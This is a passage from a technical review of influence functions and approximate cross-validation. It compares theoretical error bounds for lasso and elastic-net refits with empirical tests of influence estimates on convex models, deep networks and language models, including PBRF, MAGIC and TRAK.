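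With $\lambda = 500$, the lasso keeps the relevant feature and drops the others, and no sum is likely to be close to the threshold. Removing a point changes each sum by only about 1, so the selected set almost never changes. With $\lambda = 100$, about 320 irrelevant features enter. Many others have sums just below the threshold, and removing one point switches roughly three coefficients on or off. A larger $\lambda$ helps by selecting fewer features and by moving the threshold away from the sums of most irrelevant features. It also shrinks the remaining coefficients. At $\lambda = 500$, the estimate of the relevant coefficient is about 0.05 instead of 0.1.

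In Stephenson and Broderick's simulations, the error grew with $n$ when $\lambda$ violated their condition, but the formula was very accurate when $\lambda$ satisfied it. On 25 simulated logistic regressions with 500 points, 40,000 features and five relevant ones, the influence version was always within 0.06% of the exact cross-validation error. Smoothing the penalty with $\alpha = 100$ was orders of magnitude less accurate, and slower than exact cross-validation because it inverts a $d\times d$ matrix. On a text dataset with 20,242 documents and 30,000 features, the fixed-set influence and Newton estimates together took three minutes, while exact cross-validation would have taken over two weeks.

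### When the set changes at almost every removal

Auddy and colleagues object that this theory covers problems in which the signal becomes so strong relative to the noise that the choice of $\lambda$ hardly matters. They study the elastic net, which adds a ridge term $\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the L1 penalty, in models where $d$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the signal-to-noise ratio stays bounded.

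In a simulation with 500 points and 1,000 features, removing a single point changed the set of selected features in most cases. As the number of features $d$ rose from 1,000 to 10,000, with the number of points $n$ rising in proportion, the median number of changes to the set grew roughly as $d^{0.43}$ or $d^{0.52}$, depending on the ratio of features to points, so the typical removal affected a shrinking share of the coefficients.

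Their main theorem shows that this is enough. If no removal switches more than $D$ coefficients, or brings more than that close to switching, the largest term in the bound on the error of fixed-set Newton cross-validation is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{1}{\rho^3\min(1,\rho)^3}\sqrt{\frac{D}{n\rho}} .$$

When $\rho$ is below 1, halving it makes this term about 90 times larger, and the bound does not cover the pure lasso, where $\rho = 0$.

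For linear regression with independent normal features and normal noise, they prove that $D$ is at most of order $d^{11/12}$, again up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 features, $d^{11/12}$ is about 4,600. The simulations suggest growth closer to $\sqrt d$, which is 100. The resulting error bound falls only as $n^{-1/24}$, so halving it takes 17 million times as much data. The theorem proves that the error vanishes in the limit, but the bound is too loose to be useful for a real dataset.

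Lin and colleagues (October 2026) improve the rate and allow correlated normal features, other smooth losses and noise with much heavier tails. Their penalties can also act on blocks of coefficients that enter or leave the model together, as in the group lasso. They prove that removing a point changes about $\sqrt n$ blocks on average, up to logarithmic factors, which agrees with the growth that Auddy and colleagues measured.

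The proof relies on counting the coefficients near the threshold. Removing a typical point moves each coefficient's slope by about $1/\sqrt n$, in units where $\lambda$ stays constant as the model grows. Because the slopes don't cluster at the threshold, only a share of about $1/\sqrt n$ of the $d$ coefficients is close enough to cross it. Each crossing adds about $1/n$ to the squared error in the parameters, so $\sqrt n$ crossings add about $1/\sqrt n$. The average error in the left-out losses is at most of order $\log^{3/2}(n)/\sqrt n$.

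That is close to the accuracy of cross-validation itself. *Theoretical Analysis of Leave-one-out Cross Validation...* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2024) studies exact refits and proves that, for nonsmooth penalties with a ridge term, the cross-validation error typically differs from the true error on new data by at most order $1/\sqrt n$. An approximation error of the same order could matter less for estimating how well the model predicts than for estimating the effect of a particular point.

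### What remains unproved

Lin and colleagues prove their theorem for a restricted refit, which minimises the objective exactly for each left-out point while keeping the zero blocks at zero. In practice, analysts replace that refit with a single Newton step. Lin and colleagues prove no general bound on the error this adds, but they expect the analysis to resemble Rahnama Rad and Maleki's for smooth penalties.

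The one-coefficient table shows the difference. With $\lambda = 90$, a restricted refit correctly stops at zero, while the Newton step overshoots to −0.101. With $\lambda = 110$, both miss the coefficient that enters the model. The slower bound of Auddy and colleagues does apply to the Newton formula. According to Lin and colleagues, a 2025 analysis by P. C. Bellec also reaches a rate of nearly $1/\sqrt n$ for the elastic net and group lasso, under stricter conditions on the loss or the noise.

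An automated research system built on Gemini 4 produced the proof in the October 2026 paper, and the proof checker Lean has verified a version of the main theorem. The theorem still requires a ridge term that stays away from zero, normally distributed features and blocks of limited size. It also requires a penalty fixed in advance, so it does not cover a $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validation on the same data.

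Choosing $\lambda$ is harder than estimating the error at one value of $\lambda$, because the search crosses values at which coefficients enter or leave the model. Stephenson and Broderick restrict their guarantees to a single, fixed model, and report that approximate cross-validation can behave in unexpected and undesirable ways when used to select $\lambda$.

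## Do the predictions match actual refits, and do they for neural networks?

For convex models with a penalty, influence estimates for single training points usually match the refits closely, but for neural networks they often do not. Part of the mismatch arises because networks violate the formula's assumptions. The rest arises because refits of the same network can differ from run to run by more than the effect of removing one training point.

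### How to run a fair test

Researchers test an influence estimate by removing a training point, refitting the model and comparing the actual change with the estimate. The change is usually of order $1/n$, so a small error in the refit can hide it.

The optimiser has to stop very close to the minimum, because a leftover gradient as large as that of one data point can hide the point's effect. With 10,000 points and gradients of length about 1, one point contributes only about 0.0001 to the gradient of the average loss. Measuring the error of the influence estimate takes much more precision. If the relative error is $1/n$, the optimiser has to bring the gradient of the average loss well below 0.00000001.

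An easy check is to continue training on all the data for as long as the refit takes. If the test loss changes about as much as it did in the refit, the refit mostly measures the effect of unfinished training.

The refit also has to minimise the objective the formula is based on, with the same penalty and the same convention for $\lambda$ or $\gamma$, because a correct estimate can otherwise look wrong.

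Researchers often refit only for the points with the largest estimated effects, because those effects are the easiest to measure. This misses any point whose actual effect is large but whose estimate is small, which can happen when the point has high leverage.

Most papers summarise the comparison with a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the estimated and actual effects follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings agree. Neither changes if we multiply every estimate by ten. In the earlier ridge example with twice as many parameters as points, the estimates captured only 5% of each effect, yet both correlations would be close to 1. Fitting a line to the actual effects against the estimated ones would show the error, because the slope would be about 20 instead of 1.

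A single extreme point can also produce a high Pearson correlation. Suppose one of ten points has an estimated and an actual effect of 100, while the other nine have estimated and actual effects between −1 and 1 that are uncorrelated. The Pearson correlation is above 0.99, but the Spearman correlation is only about 0.27. A fair test should therefore include the rank correlation and the slope, and preferably a plot of the points.

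### Tests on convex models

Koh and Liang ran such a test in 2017 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They fitted a ten-class logistic regression with 7,840 parameters to 55,000 images and picked a test image that the model got wrong. They then took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that test image's loss and refitted the model without each one, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in the loss matched closely.

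The conditions favoured the estimate. All 500 images had large estimated effects, and $\gamma$ was 0.01, ten times the value that cross-validation later selected for the same dataset.

Koh and Liang also tried computing $H^{-1}g$ with a less compute-intensive method that later papers call LiSSA. Each step refines an estimate using the Hessian of one randomly chosen training point. The average of ten runs of 5,000 steps was accurate, even though the runs together sampled fewer points than the training set contained. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

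The influence-function formula gave estimates that were far too large for a linear support vector machine, a convex classifier with the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-s)$, where $s = y_i x_i^\top\theta$. This loss consists of two straight lines, so it has no curvature except at the kink between them. The Hessian then contains only the penalty, and the estimated change is $g_i/\lambda$, the largest change that the penalty permits.

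Koh and Liang fixed this by using a smooth version of the hinge,

$$t\log\big(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\big),$$

in the influence formula only. They kept the original fitted parameters and compared the estimates with refits of the original model. The Pearson correlation was 0.95 for $t = 0.001$ and still 0.91 for $t = 0.1$.

Koh and colleagues made the test harder in 2019 by removing groups of points, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They wanted the approximation to fail, so they mostly chose groups whose removal should change the model a lot. Some groups shared a feature value or formed a cluster, and others consisted of points with large influence estimates of the same sign. They built 1,700 groups for each of five datasets and fitted logistic regressions with and without each group.

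The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison, but the estimates were often far off in size. They were usually too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. The same pattern appeared in naturally occurring groups, such as all the examples written by one crowdworker.

An analyst could therefore use such estimates to find which groups matter most, but not to predict how much the model would change. The experiment does not measure leave-one-out accuracy, since even the smallest groups in the Diabetes data contained about 50 patients. The error for a single patient should be smaller.

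### Which assumptions fail in a neural network?

A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, so its loss is usually not convex in the parameters. This makes the comparison between predictions and actual refits less reliable in several ways.

The training loss may have many minima, and the result of a refit then depends on where it starts. This can happen even in a linear model with two parameters and no penalty. Suppose point A has features $(1,0)$, point B has features $(0,1)$, and both have outcome 1. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$, which fits both points exactly.

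If we remove B, every parameter vector whose first entry is 1 fits the remaining data perfectly. A warm-start refit, which starts from the old parameters, stays at $(1,1)$. A cold-start refit, which restarts from $(0,0)$, ends at $(1,0)$. The gradient of B's loss is zero at the original fit, so a first-order estimate predicts no change. This is correct for the warm start but misses the cold start's change in the second entry from 1 to 0. Networks with more parameters than training points have the same problem.

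The Hessian may also be singular, and so have no inverse, or it may have negative eigenvalues. In a direction of negative curvature, the formula moves the parameters towards a maximum of the local quadratic instead of a minimum. Damping fixes both problems if the added constant is large enough.

Another option is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which includes the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Its eigenvalues are never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as the squared and cross-entropy losses are.

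Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, to save time or to avoid overfitting. Suppose that training on the earlier example of 101 numbers with a mean of 10 stops at $\theta = 9$. Removing a 20 and training to the minimum gives $\theta = 9.9$, a change of $+0.9$. The influence estimate at $\theta = 9$ is $-11/101 \approx -0.109$. Its sign is right for the removal alone, which lowers the minimum from 10 to 9.9, but the refit raises $\theta$ because it also finishes the training.

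Finally, networks start from random parameters and process the data in random order, so two training runs on the same data give different models. Suppose the loss on a test point varies between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, and removing one training point changes the average loss by $s/100$. Estimating that change with a standard error of half its size would take about 80,000 independent runs with the point and 80,000 without it. Pairing each run with the point to a run without it, using the same random seed, reduces the number needed only if the two runs stay similar.

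### Early tests on networks

Koh and Liang nevertheless got a promising result on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 training images with the largest estimates, the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the results of warm-start refits was 0.86.

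Basu, Pope and Feizi tested many more networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because the networks were small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. They trained each network for 60,000 steps on all the data, then removed points one at a time, each time training for another 7,500 steps from the parameters learned on the full dataset.

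For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (the L2 penalty) and 0.51 without it. In another experiment, widening the layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Deeper networks also gave worse estimates. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth, and Basu, Pope and Feizi suggested that this higher curvature partly explained the errors.

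They then repeated Koh and Liang's experiment with a similar small network. With weight decay, the estimates again correlated with the refits for the most influential training images, although the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. The correlation was much lower for training images with estimates around the 30th percentile. Testing only the largest estimates had made the method look more reliable than it was for the rest of the data.

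The next table gives their rank correlations for larger networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Networks lower in the table are generally deeper. Each value uses the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest influence estimates.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
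| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates tend to get worse as networks get deeper. Weight decay has no consistent effect on CIFAR-10, where it improves the estimates for LeNet and ResNet50 but worsens them for the three networks of intermediate depth. With 40 points, a rank correlation below about 0.31 is hard to distinguish from chance, so the differences between the deepest networks on MNIST mean little.

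Their largest test shows why the refits themselves need checking. They trained a ResNet-50 on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, removed single images, and continued training for two more passes through the data. The correlations for both test images were below 0.15. But when they continued training without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one image in 1.2 million would probably have a much smaller effect, so we can't tell from this test whether the influence estimates were right.

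### Was the test at fault?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each setting and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the rank correlation. The largest eigenvalue still rose with both, which is evidence against curvature causing the poor estimates, at least in networks this small.

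Their results for larger networks were closer to the original ones. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation fell sharply as the number of parameters increased. So their reply gives reason to doubt the Iris trends, but it does not show that the formula works for deep networks.

Epifano and colleagues also criticised how researchers score the estimates. They plotted two experiments that each had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.85 between estimated and actual effects. The estimates followed the actual effects closely in the Iris experiment, apart from a difference in scale, but differed substantially from them in the MNIST experiment. The loss on the MNIST test image also fluctuated during retraining, which suggests that the network had left the minimum where the estimate was computed.

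They suggest that a first-order approximation may be too coarse to detect the effect of one point in a large dataset, and that higher-order terms could help. In the theory for convex models, however, the relative error usually falls as the dataset grows. A larger dataset instead makes the tiny effect harder to measure against the noise in the refits.

### The proximal Bregman response function

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) proposed a different explanation. They argue that the formula used for networks approximates something other than leave-one-out retraining, and does so fairly accurately.

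They split the difference between a cold-start refit and a practical influence estimate into five parts:

| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | The refit starts from the trained parameters instead of the original starting point |
| Proximity gap | Damping keeps the parameters close to their old values |
| Non-convergence gap | The estimate leaves out the effect of finishing the training |
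| Linearisation error | The estimate uses a first-order approximation |
| Solver error | The computer solves for $H^{-1}g$ only approximately |

The first three parts describe a change in the target of the estimate. To define that target, let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, and let $f(x_j;\theta)$ be the network's output for point $j$. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the parameter vector that minimises

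$$\sum_{j=1}^n D_j(\theta) \;-\; \ell_i(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\tau}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2 ,$$

where $\tau$ is the damping. The Bregman divergence $D_j$ measures how far the output for point $j$ has moved. It is the loss at the new output minus the value predicted by the tangent to the loss at the old output. For a squared loss with one output,

$$D_j(\theta) = \tfrac12\big(f(x_j;\theta)-f(x_j;\theta_s)\big)^2 .$$

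The first term therefore keeps the network's predictions close to what they were, whether or not they fit the labels. The second term removes the influence of point $i$ by favouring a higher loss on it. The third keeps the parameters near $\theta_s$. Without the second term, $\theta_s$ would be a minimum, so the PBRF does not include changes that would come from training the network further.

In the example with 101 numbers and $\theta_s = 9$, the PBRF for removing the 20 is 8.89 when there is no damping, a change of $-0.110$. This is close to the influence estimate of $-0.109$, but the actual refit changes the parameter by $+0.9$. If training had reached the minimum at 10, the PBRF would have equalled the leave-one-out refit.

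Bae and colleagues measured the five parts in networks for classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling. The first three were the largest in every task, and the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks. In a small transformer trained on newspaper text, the non-convergence gap was the largest. They had stopped training it after ten passes through the data because it was starting to overfit.

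They also compared the estimated changes in a test loss with three kinds of actual retraining on MNIST. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Cold-start refit | Warm-start refit | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

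Each network's correlations are based on removing 20 random training points, so a correlation must exceed about 0.45 in absolute value to be distinguishable from chance. All of the PBRF correlations exceed this threshold, but none of the cold-start correlations do. For logistic regression, the rank correlation with ordinary leave-one-out refits was 0.99.

Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts of the error. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth, whereas Basu, Pope and Feizi did. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. Adding damping can therefore make an estimate of the PBRF more accurate but less informative about an actual refit.

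The estimate matches the PBRF closely partly because the PBRF is defined using the same starting parameters and damping. The match still shows that the first-order step works reasonably well in these networks. The PBRF's usefulness as a target depends on the application. Bae and colleagues show that it can help find mislabelled examples, but someone who wants to know how a network would behave if it had never been trained on a certain record needs the result of retraining, which the PBRF does not provide.

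Solver errors can also be removed in some cases. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) rewrites the formula so that the number of unknowns depends on the number of training points and outputs instead of the number of parameters. This can make an exact solution feasible for a large network with a small training set. The method applies only to networks that behave almost linearly in their parameters throughout training, and it leaves the first-order error unchanged.

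### Predicting a distribution of models

If each run of training gives a different model, removing a point changes the probability of each possible result. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore try to predict how the whole distribution of trained models would change. They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". If the noise is much larger than the effect of removing the point, we should expect a low correlation with individual refits, even when the method predicts the distribution well.

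Removing a training point can also change the distribution of predictions across training runs in ways the average does not show. In a small regression example, removing one point had the largest effect on the average prediction at a test input. Removing a different point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Ordinary influence scores, which concern the average, would not have reflected that increase in variation.

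Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a reason to use the influence formula without assuming a convex loss. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of a data point through every step of training. For gradient descent on the summed loss with step size $\eta$, let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as we lower the weight of point $i$. The chain rule gives

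$$r_{t+1} = \big(I-\eta\nabla^2F(\theta_t)\big)\,r_t + \eta\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t) .$$

If training converges to a minimum with an invertible Hessian, $r_t$ converges to the solution of $Hr = g_i$, which is the influence estimate $H^{-1}g_i$.

The parameter change settles at a rate that depends on the curvature. Near a minimum, in a direction with curvature $c$, $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ produce a fraction $1-(1-\eta c)^t$ of the final change. If $\eta c = 0.001$, that is 63% after 1,000 steps and more than 99% after 5,000. If training stops early, the undamped influence formula can therefore overstate the change in directions with little curvature.

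They prove a version of this result for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of data at each step, when the network has many minima. In this case, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence estimate plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, that training reaches a local minimum quickly enough, and that the gradient of the removed point has no component in the flat directions.

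In a test on concrete-strength data, the correlation between the two methods reached about 0.9 late in training. Both methods are approximations, so this correlation does not measure leave-one-out accuracy. Separate experiments found a good match between predicted distributions and those from actual retraining, including retraining with a single point removed. These experiments test leave-one-out predictions for the distribution over many runs, not for any particular model.

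### Following one training run exactly

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove the randomness from training by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the trained model depends only on the weights of the training points. They then ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data.

MAGIC computes the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight of every training point by working backwards through the training run. Ilyas and Engstrom call this derivative the influence function. The derivative equals the $H^{-1}g$ formula for a convex model trained to its minimum, but it does not require a minimum or an invertible Hessian. It therefore avoids the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps.

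MAGIC was tested by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining with the same seeds. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The predictions were also close in value to the actual losses, which rank correlation does not measure.

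This is strong evidence that a first-order approximation can work in large networks if the derivative is correct. But 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so the test does not measure leave-one-out accuracy directly. The linear approximation should be better for one image than for 500, although errors in the single-image estimates could cancel when MAGIC adds them up.

The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. If training is not smooth, even an exact derivative is of little use for predicting what happens when a point's weight drops to zero. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom modify them where necessary.

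### TRAK

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes a cheaper route. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values, so that each point's output gradient plays the role of its feature vector. A random projection then shortens these gradients from $d$ numbers to $k$. If $z_i$ is the shortened gradient for point $i$, the predicted change in a test output from removing that point is

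$$\frac{\phi_i'\;z_{\text{test}}^\top Q^{-1}z_i}{1-\phi_i''\,z_i^\top Q^{-1}z_i}, \qquad Q = \sum_{j=1}^n \phi_j''\,z_jz_j^\top ,$$

where $\phi_i'$ and $\phi_i''$ are again the first and second derivatives of the point's loss with respect to its output. This is the Newton-step formula for a generalised linear model, with the leverage in the denominator. In practice, TRAK often leaves out the denominator and averages the results from several trained networks.

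Tong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compare this formula with exact leave-one-out refits in *Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings*. Their theory covers large datasets and models that meet certain smoothness and curvature conditions, including networks with one hidden layer. They prove that the Newton step adds negligible error, but treating the model as linear can cause an error as large as the effect being estimated.

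TRAK can still separate training points with large effects from those with small ones. A training point closely related to the test point typically has a much larger effect than an unrelated one, and the linear approximation preserves this difference. The random projection reduces the difference by shrinking the estimates for related points more than those for unrelated points. In a simulation with three classes and 200 parameters, the estimates for the two groups differed little after projection to 50 dimensions.

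Tong and colleagues also removed single images from CIFAR-10. To make the refits feasible, they shrank the images to 8 by 8 pixels and fitted a logistic regression with 1,728 parameters to all 50,000 images. They compared the exact effects of removal with the linear approximation, without projection, for 100 training images and 100 test images.

The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.92, despite large errors in the predicted sizes. For 68 of the 100 test images, the approximation correctly identified the training image with the largest positive effect. It never got the top five in the right order, but between 70% and 78% of the images in its top 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 belonged there.

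These results come from actual leave-one-out retraining, but of logistic regression rather than a deep network. The errors are also specific to TRAK. With more than two classes, the single output that TRAK uses is not linear in the parameters, even in logistic regression. Koh and Liang used the full Hessian, which includes the curvature that TRAK ignores, and their estimates for ten-class MNIST closely matched the refits.

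### Do the scores find the right text?

For language models, researchers often care less about a document's exact effect than about whether the highest-scoring documents are relevant. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

They chose properties that they could filter out of the training text. Some were grammatical, such as the use of "himself" and "herself", and others were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each property, they trained one model on all the text and another with the text containing that property removed. They kept the test questions that only the full model got right. Its success on these questions suggests it had learned the answers from the removed text. Then they checked whether influence scores for those questions pointed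 to that text.

The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property itself. The proportion that did depended on the property, the model's size and the Hessian approximation. A sentence can score highly because it resembles the question in some other way.

Sindlinger and colleagues removed all examples with a given property together and scaled all gradients to length 1 before comparing them, so their experiment does not measure leave-one-out accuracy. The scaling stops a few examples with very large gradients from dominating the ranking, but it discards the information needed to predict how much the loss would change.
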